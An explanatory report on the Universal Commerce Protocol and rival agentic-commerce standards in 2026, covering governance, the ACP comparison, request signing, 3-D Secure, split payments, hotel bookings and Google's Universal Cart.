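Moving UCP to an independent foundation would help. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance for this reason, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A also have outside hosts. But foundations also give companies influence. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has a working group on agentic commerce, gives each of its eight Platinum members a seat on its Technical Committee. MCP's governance rules limit company influence further by giving membership to individuals rather than companies.

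On balance, UCP is an open standard that its founders control, although the April expansion reduced their control. For most retailers, council votes probably matter less than Google's power as a platform, because even a balanced council couldn't make Google accept a retailer or rank its products higher.

### Sitting on the council and using the protocol

Amazon got its seat eight months after blocking web crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The seat alone doesn't let Gemini buy from Amazon, but Modern Retail's *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy* (2026) described the move as a sign of change. Shopifreaks' *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join The Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) reported speculation that Amazon might open its site to other companies' agents. That is possible, but Amazon would also have good reason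 to want a say in a standard its competitors use.

Google does not immediately adopt every UCP draft. UCP published one for hotel bookings on 25 September, and three days later Southern (2026) reported in *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking* that Google would adopt it "over the coming months".

Companies that join UCP can also support ACP. Target and Wayfair sit on UCP's Tech Council and send product data to ChatGPT through ACP. Meta is also on the council, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names it as one of the three companies that built ACP.

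### The end of Instant Checkout

In November 2025, Walmart began selling about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, Walmart's executive in charge of product and design, told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when they clicked through to Walmart's website. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* dates the WIRED report to 18 March 2026 and calls the figure one of the first hard results from a major retailer.

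Taken literally, the figure means that if, say, 3% of the people who clicked through bought something, only 1% would have bought inside ChatGPT. Walmart didn't give the actual rates. The two groups may also have differed, since people who open Walmart's website may be more determined to buy, and many probably have an account there with a saved address and card. The figure is strong evidence that Walmart had little reason to continue with Instant Checkout, but weaker evidence about checkouts inside AI assistants in general.

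OpenAI had already removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Lumar's *ACP*, citing Forrester, says only about 30 retailers ever went live. At launch, OpenAI had promised more than a million Shopify merchants.

On 24 March, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire ...". OpenAI would focus on helping people find products and let retailers use their own checkouts. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* found that OpenAI had not yet updated its documentation, which still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

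Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) lists the reported difficulties: signing up retailers, keeping product data accurate, selling several items at once and including loyalty schemes. The difficulties with multi-item orders and loyalty schemes support Shopify's argument that a shopping protocol has to handle more than a simple purchase. But UCP doesn't remove the difficulties with sign-up and data accuracy, because retailers still have to get through Google's selection process and maintain their data.

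Retailers replaced Instant Checkout in different ways:

- For Shopify merchants, ChatGPT opens the retailer's own store in a browser inside the app.
- Walmart put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, with account linking, loyalty benefits and Walmart's own payment system. The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* reports the same plan for Gemini, even though Walmart co-developed UCP.
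- Etsy started work on a ChatGPT app because it expected more control than with OpenAI's template, a spokesperson told Modern Retail (2026).

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). This time, its agents pay on retailers' websites using American Express, Mastercard or Visa. The agents don't see the card number, and every purchase needs a security check, such as Face ID (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). The wallet was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

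With the wallet, retailers can keep their existing payment systems, but they have to make sure their websites don't block agents and their fraud checks recognise legitimate orders. This approach is closer to Google's agentic checkout of November 2025 than to Instant Checkout.

### UCP and ACP compared

The two standards are much more alike than they were in January. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) added capability negotiation on 16 January, five days after UCP's launch, and extensions, discounts and payment handlers on 30 January. Its 17 April release added carts, product feeds, orders, authentication and MCP, nine days after UCP released carts and product search. Both groups had to satisfy many of the same retailers, so the timing doesn't show that either copied the other. ACP's quick addition of discounts shows that the missing discount field in its first version was easy to fix.

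| | UCP, release 2026-08-25 | ACP, release 2026-04-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the retailer | Profile at `/.well-known/ucp` | Optional file at `/.well-known/acp.json`, still a proposal |
| Scope | Product search, carts, checkout, orders and account linking; hotels and food in development | Product feeds, carts, checkout, orders and account access |
| Checkout data | Retailer's system calculates the totals and returns the session | Same principle, with different field names and statuses |
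| Payment | Payment handlers, with optional AP2 mandates | Payment handlers and tokens limited to one retailer and amount |
| Transports | REST, MCP, A2A and embedded | REST and MCP |
| Control | Google and Shopify permanently, with Stripe and elected members | OpenAI and Stripe as founding maintainers |
| Where shoppers meet it | Checkout in Google Search and Gemini | Product discovery in ChatGPT |

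The biggest practical difference between ACP and UCP is how an agent finds a retailer. ACP specifies an equivalent of the UCP profile, but a search by Lumar on 5 October found no retailer or platform using it. ACP's website still directs AI companies that want to adopt the standard to get in touch by email.

ACP also has no standard way to sign requests, according to *ACP*, a guide from the payments company xpay. A request carries an access token that the platform or retailer issued, and the two sides must agree on how to verify who sent the request. UCP avoids the need for this agreement by including public keys in each side's profile.

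Each AI platform decides which retailers to admit under ACP, as Google does for its UCP checkout, so adopting either standard doesn't entitle a retailer to sell on a particular platform. Retailers can also refuse particular agents under both standards.

### Supporting both

A retailer can support both standards with one system for stock, prices, tax and shipping, and one contract with a payment service provider. NVIDIA publishes sample retail software that covers both standards.

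The luggage shop has to build the connections on top of these systems twice, once for ACP and once for UCP. When it is ready to take payment for a suitcase, for example, its system has to return `ready_for_payment` to an ACP platform and `ready_for_complete` to a UCP platform. The shop also has to convert its product data, addresses, discounts and order updates into two formats, test both connections whenever either standard changes, and apply separately to each AI company.

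Large intermediaries can do much of the work of connecting retailers to AI agents. Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) describes a service in which a retailer uploads its product catalogue and chooses which agents may sell from it. Stripe planned to add Gemini and AI Mode through UCP. Shopify already sends its merchants' product data to ChatGPT without the merchants having to do anything.

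This is convenient, but it makes retailers more dependent on Stripe and Shopify, which are also on UCP's Governing Council. A retailer that runs its own software currently seems to have little reason to build ACP's checkout as well, because ChatGPT no longer uses it for most purchases. Sending ChatGPT a product feed takes much less work and could still bring in customers.

### Identifying agents and paying by card

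*Agentic Commerce Protocols* (Moraru, 2026) compares UCP, ACP and AP2 with two card-network schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. These standards do different jobs, so a retailer wouldn't choose just one of them. The card networks' schemes help a retailer recognise an agent and accept its payment, but they don't define a cart or a delivery option.

Many shops block automated visitors because some copy prices or test stolen cards. Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops recognize approved agents. An approved agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists. The signature applies only to that shop's site and expires quickly, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. It also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

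UCP can verify signatures too, but anyone can publish a UCP profile. Visa adds its own approval, which gives the shop a reason to trust an agent it has never seen. Visa built its scheme on Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signed bot requests, and UCP now stores keys in a format compatible with that standard, so the two can work together.

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. Mastercard registers an agent and issues a token tied to that agent and to the shopper's permission, so a thief can't use the token with another agent. Mastercard also has Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the shopper authorised, which overlaps with AP2's mandates.

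Mastercard's guide for retailers, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, puts direct connections such as UCP at the third and most advanced level. The first two levels are for agents that read ordinary web pages and fill in forms. Mastercard recommends getting these right first, which is sensible while so many agents still shop that way.

### Agents that use the shop's own page

WebMCP lets a web page give an agent in the shopper's browser a list of tools, such as "search products" or "add to cart", so the agent doesn't have to work out how to use the page's buttons. Search Engine Journal reported in late September that Shopify had extended WebMCP to checkout.

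With WebMCP, the agent works in the page the shopper has open, so the shop can use its normal login, cart and design, and the shopper can watch or take over. The agent doesn't need a UCP profile, but it has to open each shop's page, while a platform using UCP can contact the shop's system directly. WebMCP therefore suits a shopper who has already chosen a shop, and UCP is better for an assistant like Gemini that sells from many shops in its own interface.

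In October, クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか* (2026) covered another new standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta leads with the software company Sierra. Meta now has a role in at least three agent standards. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that competing AI companies were working on shared protocols for agents. UCP may have reduced the number of separate shop connections, but companies now also have to choose which standards to support.

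### One suitcase, several standards

Suppose a shopper asks a general assistant for a blue carry-on suitcase under $250, and every company involved supports the standards it needs. The purchase could go like this:

1. The assistant passes the request to a specialised shopping agent through A2A.
2. The shopping agent reads the luggage shop's UCP profile. It then calls the shop's product search through MCP and finds a blue suitcase for $220.
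3. The agent signs its requests under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, so the shop can recognise it as an approved agent.
4. The agent opens a UCP checkout session and sends the shopper's address. The shop's system adds $18 in tax and free shipping, for a total of $238.
5. The shopper approves the order. AP2 mandates record the approval, and the credential provider releases a token for the shopper's Visa card. For a Mastercard, Agent Pay could supply the token.
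6. The platform sends the mandates and token in UCP's Complete request. The shop's payment service provider charges $238, and the shop's system creates the order.
7. When the suitcase ships, the shop's system sends an update through UCP, and the assistant tells the shopper.

If the shop needed a choice that its UCP connection couldn't accept, such as the lettering for a luggage tag, it could return a link to its checkout page. An agent in the shopper's browser could then use WebMCP to fill in the lettering, if the page offered a tool for it.

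Most purchases don't need all of these standards. Google's checkout appears to work with just UCP and ordinary Google Pay credentials. Each additional standard can prevent one kind of mistake or fraud, but it also adds another place where a purchase can fail. For example, if a shop's security software doesn't recognise the agent's signature, the software may block the request before it reaches the UCP system. The agent would then receive a generic web error instead of a UCP message with a link to the shop, and might wrongly tell the shopper that the shop is offline.

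## August and September 2026: proof of identity, card checks and new industries

A shop's security software may block an agent it doesn't recognise, so agents need a reliable way to identify themselves. Release 2026-08-25, the fourth version of UCP, has detailed rules for this. It also lets a platform show shoppers their bank's security check, allows several payment methods for one order and adds functions for groceries. According to Handa, more than 112 people contributed to UCP between January and the autumn.

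### Who sent the request?

Any program could name Google's profile in its request, so a platform can add a signature made with the secret key that matches a public key in its own profile. UCP uses the web standard RFC 9421, which Backman, Richer and Sporny set out in *HTTP Message Signatures*. Here is how an assistant might ask the luggage shop to open a checkout for a blue suitcase, with the long codes shortened:

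```
POST /ucp/checkout-sessions
Host: luggage.example
Content-Type: application/json
UCP-Agent: profile="https://assistant.example/profile.json"
Idempotency-Key: 550e8400...
Content-Digest: sha-256=:p7Rw2d...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-type"
  "content-digest" "idempotency-key" "ucp-agent");keyid="assistant-2026"
Signature: sig1=:6G4i8T...:

{"line_items": [{"item": {"id": "SC-1042"}, "quantity": 1}]}
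```

The last line is the body, which contains the order. The platform hashes it and puts the result in `Content-Digest`. It then lists the parts it is signing in `Signature-Input` and signs them with its secret key. The shop's system checks the request in five steps:

1. It fetches the profile named in `UCP-Agent`, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It looks in the profile's `keys` list for the key `assistant-2026`.
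3. It checks that the signature covers every required part.
4. It hashes the body it received and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.
5. It uses the public key to verify the signature.

The third step matters because RFC 9421 lets senders choose what to sign, and a signature protects only the parts it covers. UCP therefore has a fixed list:

| Part | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
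|---|---|
| Body, through its hash and content type | Change the items or the delivery address |
| Host and path | Send the request to another shop, or use it for another operation |
| Method, such as `POST` | Turn one kind of request into another |
| Query, the part of a web address after "?" | Change the options in the address |
| Profile address | Make the request appear to come from another platform |
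| Idempotency key | Replace the key, so that a copy looks like a new request |

Leaving the body of a request unsigned would be the most dangerous omission. Encryption protects a request between two machines, but a large shop may have several servers that decrypt and forward it. An attacker who controlled one of these servers could change one suitcase to 20 or replace the delivery address, and the signature would still be valid.

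The hash covers the exact bytes of the body, so even a harmless change, such as a server removing a few spaces, makes the signature invalid. AP2 mandates avoid this by converting the data to a standard form first, but servers that relay an ordinary request must leave its body unchanged.

An attacker could also copy a whole signed request and resend it. In the July draft of UCP's *Message Signatures*, the retailer's system remembers each idempotency key for at least 24 hours and answers a copy with the original reply. A copy of a Complete request sent after that shouldn't cause a second purchase either, because the original session will have ended.

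If someone steals a platform's secret key, the platform has to remove the matching public key from its profile. The thief's signatures remain valid until it does, and a shop with a saved copy of the profile may accept them for a little longer. UCP recommends replacing keys every 90 days.

In January, requests had a single `Request-Signature` header, as in Handa and Gupta's flower-shop demonstration. The rules didn't fully specify what the signature had to cover. If it covered only the body, an attacker could copy the request and send it to a different address. The April release switched to RFC 9421, and the August release put all of a profile's public keys in one list.

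Platforms can use an API key or another credential from the retailer instead of signing their requests. The retailer's system must then check that the credential belongs to the platform named in `UCP-Agent`. But retailers must sign the order updates they send to platforms.

### One signature for two systems

A shop's security software may support Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signed bot requests, but not UCP. A platform can satisfy both with one signature. It adds a `Signature-Agent` header that shows where to find its keys, and signs that header along with everything UCP requires. It also adds the signature's creation and expiry times and the label `web-bot-auth`. The security software finds the key through `Signature-Agent`, while the UCP system behind it can use `UCP-Agent`.

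This works in only one direction, because a minimal Web Bot Auth signature covers the shop's host name and the `Signature-Agent` header but not the order. Such a signature may be enough to let a bot read a product page, but UCP rejects it as proof of who sent a purchase.

### Who wrote the schema?

A platform also needs to know where a retailer's schemas come from, because it uses them to check every message. An attacker who passed off a fake version of UCP's checkout schema could leave out the rule that a checkout needs a total.

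UCP prevents this by checking that the schema's domain matches the capability's name, which it calls authority binding. The platform reverses the host in the schema's web address and compares it with the start of the name, one whole part at a time:

| Name | Host of the schema | Reversed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | `ucp.dev` | `dev.ucp` | Accepted |
| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | `shopping.ucp.dev` | `dev.ucp.shopping` | Accepted |
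| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | `evil.example` | `example.evil` | Rejected |
| `com.examplecorp.pay` | `example.com` | `com.example` | Rejected |
| `com.example.pay` | `cdn.example.com` | `com.example.cdn` | Rejected |

Whole parts matter in the fourth row because `com.examplecorp` starts with `com.example` but refers to a different company's domain. The last row may annoy honest developers, since many companies keep their files on a separate host such as `cdn.example.com` and have to move the schema to a host that matches its name.

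Attackers can also disguise an address. In `https://ucp.dev@evil.example/x.json`, the host is `evil.example`, and `ucp.dev` is only a username. Under UCP's rules, platforms are to reject any schema address that contains a username.

The owner of `evil.example` can still publish a harmful extension called `example.evil.shopping.checkout`, and it will pass. A developer could also register a domain that looks like a well-known company's. Platforms still have to decide whose extensions to support.

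### Opening an address from a stranger

To check a new platform's signature, the retailer's server has to open an address that the platform chose. An attacker could use this to reach addresses that are closed to the public. On many cloud servers, for example, 169.254.169.254 leads to an internal service that can hold the server's credentials.

UCP therefore requires retailers to reject profile addresses that lead to private networks or this internal service. They must also refuse redirects, because a harmless-looking address could forward the server to a forbidden one. UCP recommends checking the numerical address as well as the name, because an attacker can make an ordinary domain point to a private address.

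UCP recommends limiting how many profiles the server stores for unknown platforms and how often it fetches new ones. If a signature uses a key that isn't in the saved profile, the server may fetch the profile again in case the platform has changed its keys, but at most about once a minute. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger a download with every invented key.

### Can any platform connect without registering?

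The documentation says "any platform with a discoverable profile can interact with any business without prior registration". But UCP recommends that retailers keep a list of approved platforms, in addition to any access rules of their own. The July draft on signatures has an error code, `profile_not_trusted`, for platforms that aren't on the list.

These statements are compatible if "without registration" describes only what the technology requires. Public keys let a retailer identify a new platform without first giving it a password, which saves work for both. The retailer can still refuse to sell to it. Adyen, for example, requires platforms to have an Adyen API key to use its UCP service, so they need an account first.

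Approved platforms are also exempt from the limit on new profiles, so an attacker who uses up the limit by flooding a shop with fake profiles could affect only honest newcomers.

Open access is probably most realistic for product searches, where a bad request does the shop little harm. For payments, a retailer has good reason to want a contract, or at least some history with the platform. A new agent company can therefore identify itself to any UCP retailer, but it shouldn't assume it will be able to buy from all of them.

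### When the bank wants to check the shopper

3-D Secure lets the bank that issued a card check that the person paying is the cardholder, for instance by sending a code or asking for approval in its app. On a shop's website, the bank's page opens during checkout, but when the shopper is talking to an agent, the platform has to open that page.

UCP already had a simple way to do this, which still works. The retailer's system returns `requires_escalation` with a link to the bank's check, and the platform opens the link and then tries to complete the purchase again. The August release adds UCP's *Payment Authentication Extension* (2026), which gives the platform more precise instructions. It defines two actions, which are tasks for the platform.

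Suppose the shopper has approved the $238 total for the suitcase and shipping and tax, and the platform has sent the Complete request:

1. The shop's system accepts the request and changes the status to `complete_in_progress`. It may first return a `device_data_collection` action, with the address of an invisible page.
2. The platform loads the page, which sends details of the device or browser directly to the shop or its payment provider, as UCP's *Payment Device Data Collection Action* explains. The bank can use such details to judge the risk.
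3. If the bank wants to check the shopper, the shop's system returns a second action, `three_ds_challenge`, with the address of a visible page.
4. The platform opens this page in a separate window and blocks the rest of the checkout. The shopper enters the code or approves the payment.
5. The page sends `action.done`, and the platform closes the window.
6. The platform reads the session again, for up to 30 seconds if necessary, to find out whether the purchase went through.

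The last step is necessary because `action.done` only means that the bank's page has finished. The page should also send it if the shopper presses "cancel". UCP's *Payment 3DS Challenge Action* allows only the retailer's system to report the result, which it gets from its payment provider. The platform must not guess the result from the text on the page, so an agent can't tell the shopper that the suitcase is on its way just because the page shows "Thank you".

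Scammers could also exploit the window, because shoppers expect their bank to ask for a code there. UCP therefore requires each payment handler that uses these actions to specify which sites the pages can come from. The platform must refuse pages from any other site, even if the retailer supplied the address.

If the shopper closes the window, the platform can't reopen the same check. It reads the session again, and the shop's system can offer a new check with a new ID. The shopper can't switch cards while the status is `complete_in_progress`. If the payment attempt ends and the session reopens, they can try another card. Otherwise, the platform may have to send them to the shop's website.

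Someone has to be there to respond. The card industry's rules give the bank's system ten minutes for each screen it shows, so an agent that buys concert tickets while its owner is asleep could lose them. A voice assistant without a screen can't use the extension, because a platform may list the extension only if the platform can display both kinds of page.

Retailers don't have to support any of this. Shopify's storefronts gained no new capabilities with the August release, so they presumably still use the simpler method.

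### Paying with a gift card and a credit card

UCP's *Split Payments Extension* lets a retailer list the combinations of payment methods it accepts for one order. In the documentation's example, a shop allows:

- one card, with up to two gift cards or store credits
- one to five gift cards
- two cards

A shopper with two credit cards and a gift card could not use all three, because that matches none of the combinations.

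The order of the payment methods matters when the buyer doesn't give amounts. Suppose someone buys a $50 item and lists a gift card first and a credit card second. If the shop's system finds $10 on the gift card, it takes all of it and charges the remaining $40 to the credit card. If the gift card is empty, the credit card pays the full $50, and UCP doesn't treat this as an error.

That could surprise a shopper who thought the gift card had $40 left. They approved the $50 total but may not have known how much would go on the credit card. The platform can avoid this by giving an amount for each payment method. If it requests $40 from a gift card with only $10 left, the payment fails and the shopper can decide what to do.

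A split payment has to succeed completely or not at all, because otherwise a shopper could lose the gift card balance on an order that never went through. If the bank declines the credit card, the shop must release the $10 it reserved on the gift card. The platform can then offer another card, but it has to send both payment methods again with a new idempotency key.

A shopper who splits a payment between two credit cards may also face a security check from each bank, so every 3-D Secure action includes the ID of the payment method it belongs to.

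### Which parts have their own version

Every capability and extension that Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) publishes has the date of its release, even if nothing in it has changed. The specification doesn't allow checkout to move to a new version while carts stay on an old one, although UCP announced the August release with the phrase "independent capability versioning", which suggests otherwise.

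Other companies' extensions can have their own version dates. In the luggage shop's profile, the cart, checkout, fulfilment and discount entries are all dated 2026-08-25, while the gift-wrap extension has versions from March and June. If the shop listed the April version of the cart in the same profile, platforms would have to ignore that entry. To support April's cart, the shop needs a separate profile for the whole April release. Payment handlers also have their own version dates, because the companies that write them decide when to update them.

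All of UCP's own parts are tested together before each release, which is easier than testing every possible combination. But a platform that wants one new feature has to adopt the whole release. UCP doesn't set a date for retiring old releases, and each retailer decides how long to support them.

UCP can add optional fields to a published release or fix mistakes in it without changing its date, as it did when it replaced account linking in the April release. Under the current rules, a change that breaks existing software normally has to wait for the next release. The Governing Council can make an exception for a serious defect, such as a security problem, but must give notice.

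Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* lists three breaking changes in August:

| Part | Change | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment | New data structure | Rewrite how their software reads and sends delivery choices |
| Buyer consent | A flexible list replaces four fixed yes/no fields | Convert each answer to the new format |
| Public keys | One list in a standard format | Publish and look for keys in the new place |

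Software that looks only for the old name of the AP2 mandates extension won't find it in an August profile either.

The extension's new name is part of a wider reorganisation of UCP. Payments, loyalty, locations and account linking used to be closely tied to shopping. Restaurants and hotels need them too, so they can now use these shared parts and add their own, such as menus or bookings.

### Groceries sold by weight

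Grocery orders are difficult because the shop may not know the exact quantity until someone packs the order. UCP records weights as whole numbers with a scale, which sets the number of decimal places. For example, a quantity of 200 with a scale of 2 means 2.00, and the shop adds the unit, such as pounds.

Suppose someone orders 2.00 pounds of bananas at $0.79 a pound, for $1.58. The packer finds a 1.90-pound bunch, which costs $1.50. The shop's system records the lower weight and an 8-cent refund together, so the agent can explain why the shopper paid less. A 2.10-pound bunch is more awkward, because it costs $1.66 and the shopper approved only $1.58. The shop could charge $1.58 anyway, pick a smaller bunch or get permission in advance to charge a little more.

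Agents can also search for a retailer's branches and get their addresses, map coordinates and opening hours in a standard format. This is useful for someone who wants to collect groceries on the way home. Shoppers may not yet be able to buy those groceries through Gemini, and Search Engine Journal found no promise of this in the release.

### Restaurants and hotel rooms

Food ordering is at an earlier stage. Google has opened a waitlist for restaurants and plans to support collection and delivery through services such as Google Maps, but hasn't published the detailed specifications. They would need to cover menus, tips, delivery notes and a good way to customise dishes. The base checkout has no field for requests such as "no onions" or the words to engrave on a bracelet, and sending every customised food order to the restaurant's website would be impractical.

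Hotels are further along. UCP's draft of 25 September, `dev.ucp.lodging.booking`, covers live prices and availability, guest details and payment schedules. In June, Hospitality Net's opinion piece *Hotels in the cart* had argued that a retail checkout is a poor fit for hotel rooms, which aren't shipped or returned. Guests instead cancel or change the dates, and the rate they chose determines whether that is free.

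| | Suitcase | Hotel stay |
|---|---|---|
| What the shopper chooses | Product, colour and delivery | Dates, room, guests and rate |
| Stock | The shop can order more | The hotel has a fixed number of rooms each night |
| Payment | Usually when ordering or at shipment | Perhaps a deposit now and the rest on arrival |
| If plans change | Cancel before shipment or return it | Change the dates or cancel, depending on the rate |

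For example, a hotel might charge $600 for three nights, with a $120 deposit now and $480 on arrival. It can't put a hold on the card for the full amount when someone books months ahead, because card holds usually lapse after about a week. The agent has to show both payments and the deadline for free cancellation before the guest agrees. A cheaper rate that doesn't allow cancellation could cost the guest more if they have to cancel.

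The guests can affect the price too. If a couple adds a child, the hotel may need to offer a different room or charge more tax. Google expects the hotel's system to recalculate rates, taxes and fees as guests enter their details, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* about hotel bookings.

Google also checks the price and availability with the hotel before it enables the "Book" button. Two people could still see the last room as available and press the button at almost the same time, and a hotel can't add another room for that night the way a florist can get more roses the next day. Holding the room for a few minutes while the guest pays would solve this, but Google mentions only a check.

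The first version covers one room per booking and may later be extended to several. Google describes the process only up to the completed booking and doesn't mention changes or cancellations. Agents may therefore at first be able to book a room but not change the dates, so guests would have to contact the hotel to do that.

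## September to December 2026: Universal Cart and the evidence on use

On 15 October 2026, Google began rolling out Universal Cart in Search and the Gemini app in the United States. Shoppers can save products from different retailers, then pay on Google or finish the purchase on the retailer's site. Both routes use UCP. The protocol had been public for nine months by then, but it was still hard to tell how many retailers used it or how much they sold through it.

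### What Universal Cart does

*An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) presents Universal Cart as a way to make holiday shopping easier. *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) repeats Google's example of a shopper who saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode, then adds a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss in Gemini. When the shopper returns later, all three are in the same cart.

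Google notifies the shopper if a saved item gets cheaper or returns to stock. It also shows discount codes and suggests which card in Google Wallet to pay with. The retailers it named were Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair, plus "many Shopify merchants".

In May, Google promised the cart for the summer, with YouTube and Gmail to follow. It also described a check on whether products work together, such as the parts of a custom PC. The launch post mentions none of these.

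The cart quickly reached ordinary search results too. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) describes a panel for a $70 phone case from the retailer Casely. The code FALL15 takes 15% ($10.50) off, leaving $59.50 plus tax. "Visit site" is still the largest button, with "Add to cart" and "Buy now" below it. The code had ten days left, so the price would presumably be back to $70 for a shopper who saved the case for two weeks.

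### One cart, several orders

Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that shoppers could add products from several retailers and "check out in a single" cart. Google's instructions for retailers suggest that this would produce several orders rather than the single order the wording implies. According to Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, Google opens a checkout session when the shopper selects "Buy now" on a product or "Checkout on Google" in the cart. Each session belongs to one retailer, which can price and sell only its own goods. Google's mock-up of the cart, as Rijo describes it, also shows a single retailer with its own "Buy now" button.

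The handbag, sweater and lip gloss would therefore become three orders, each with its own confirmation, delivery and return policy. Suppose two shops both offer free delivery on orders over $50, and the cart holds a $30 item from each. The items come to $60, but the shopper still pays for delivery twice.

Google could add a button that completes several sessions one after another, but its instructions don't describe one. Such a button would also have to handle partial failures. For example, the sweater could sell out after the shopper had already bought the handbag to go with it.

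For each retailer, the shopper may have one or both of these ways to buy:

| | Pay on Google | Transfer to the shop's site |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first request | `POST /checkout-sessions` | `POST /carts` |
| What Google sends first | Items, quantities, and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code | Items and quantities |
| Where the shopper pays | On Google, with Google Pay | In the shop's own checkout |
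| Order updates to Google | Required | Not required |

### How a cart moves to the shop's site

Cart transfer uses the cart capability that UCP added in April. Google's *购物车 API 实现*, a Chinese-language reference for developers, illustrates it with two red T-shirts at $25 each:

1. The shopper adds the T-shirts to the cart. Google keeps the list on its own systems and doesn't contact the shop.
2. The shopper chooses to check out on the shop's site. Google sends one request with all the items from that shop.
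3. The shop's system creates a cart and returns the prices, an estimated total of 5000 cents and a `continue_url`.
4. Google sends the shopper to that link, where the filled cart is waiting.

The request in the second step is very short:

```json
{
  "line_items": [
    { "item": { "id": "item_123" }, "quantity": 2 }
  ]
}
```

It contains no price, so the shop's system has to supply the current one. UCP's *Cart Capability* makes the `continue_url` optional, but Google requires it because the shopper needs a page to go to.

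According to Google's *Cart API*, a retailer's system must support UCP release 2026-04-08 to use cart transfer. A retailer that supports only the August release therefore can't use it, even though August is UCP's current version.

Cart transfer needs no payment handlers, because the shopper pays in the shop's usual checkout. A shop can therefore join without accepting Google Pay, and it can offer the shopper a matching product or a loyalty discount before they pay.

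But the transfer goes only one way. If the shopper removes one of two T-shirts on the shop's site, Google's cart may still show both. The shop doesn't have to send order updates, so Gemini may have no record of whether the shopper bought anything or when the order will arrive.

The link can also fail to restore the cart. Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery* warns that shoppers sent to a shop that uses the company's software arrive at an empty cart unless the shop has installed a storefront plugin. Even with the plugin, the link must contain the right IDs. Shoppers who have to find their items again may well give up.

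### What retailers learn from abandoned carts

When someone leaves a suitcase in the cart on a shop's own site, the shop can usually see it. The shop can email them a reminder if it has their email address, or pay for ads that show them the suitcase elsewhere, which advertisers call retargeting. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) reported that Universal Cart changes both retargeting and where the data is held.

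How much a retailer learns depends on where the shopper stops:

| What the shopper does | What the retailer can see |
|---|---|
| Saves a suitcase on Google and leaves it there | Nothing about that cart |
| Transfers the cart, then leaves the shop's site | The items and the visit to the site |
| Starts to pay on Google, then stops | An unfinished checkout session with the items and a rough location |
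| Buys on Google | The full order, but no visit to the site |

The first row depends on when Google contacts the shop, and Google's documents conflict on this. Google's *導入 Cart API* (2026) states that Google sends the request when the shopper first clicks "Add to cart", which would let the shop see a cart from the start. But the same page also states that Google sends it when the shopper chooses to transfer. According to the other version, Google collects the items first and contacts the shop only at the transfer. This is probably correct, since Rijo reported in November that retailers see nothing of a saved cart until the transfer.

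Google's *Monitor and optimize your integration* lists the figures that retailers can see in Merchant Center, including the number of cart transfers and the average cart value. For purchases on Google, retailers can see the number of clicks on the "Buy now" button, completed purchases and cancellations. If the luggage shop had 400 clicks and 100 purchases, it would know that three quarters of the clicks didn't lead to a purchase, but not why.

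The list has no figure for carts that shoppers never transfer, so the luggage shop can't tell whether ten people or 10,000 saved its suitcase. The shop might still benefit from cutting the price from $220 to $200 if Google alerts everyone who saved it, but it can't judge beforehand whether the cut is worthwhile.

Even completed sales leave gaps in a retailer's data. According to Aimerce's *Google just built a checkout layer on top of your store*, a purchase on Google appears in the shop's order system but doesn't trigger the tracking code on its website, so the shop loses its usual record of what led the customer to the shop. Aimerce sells to online shops and has an interest in the problem, but the point follows because tracking code runs only when someone opens the page.

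A retailer can recover part of this by recording Google's requests on its own server. Google's *Use BigQuery to store and analyze UCP events (optional)* offers sample software that does this. The software can show how many checkout sessions became orders, but not the carts that never left Google. According to Rijo, Google also hasn't documented how it counts a sale that begins with a click on a retailer's ad and ends on Google's page. Without that information, retailers may find it hard to judge whether an ad paid for itself.

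### The Merchant Center integration hub

Retailers set up these routes in the UCP integration hub, a new part of Merchant Center. In early September, only pilot retailers in the United States could see the hub. Southern (2026) reported on 16 September, in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*, that Google was adding cart transfer and checkout testing. A gradual US rollout followed in October.

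Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* gives retailers three choices:

| Choice | What the retailer has to build | What the hub checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cart transfer | The Cart API | Product IDs and a test transfer |
| Native checkout | Requests to create, update and complete a checkout | Account settings, a test purchase and order updates |
| Identity linking | An OAuth 2.0 login | "Coming soon" |

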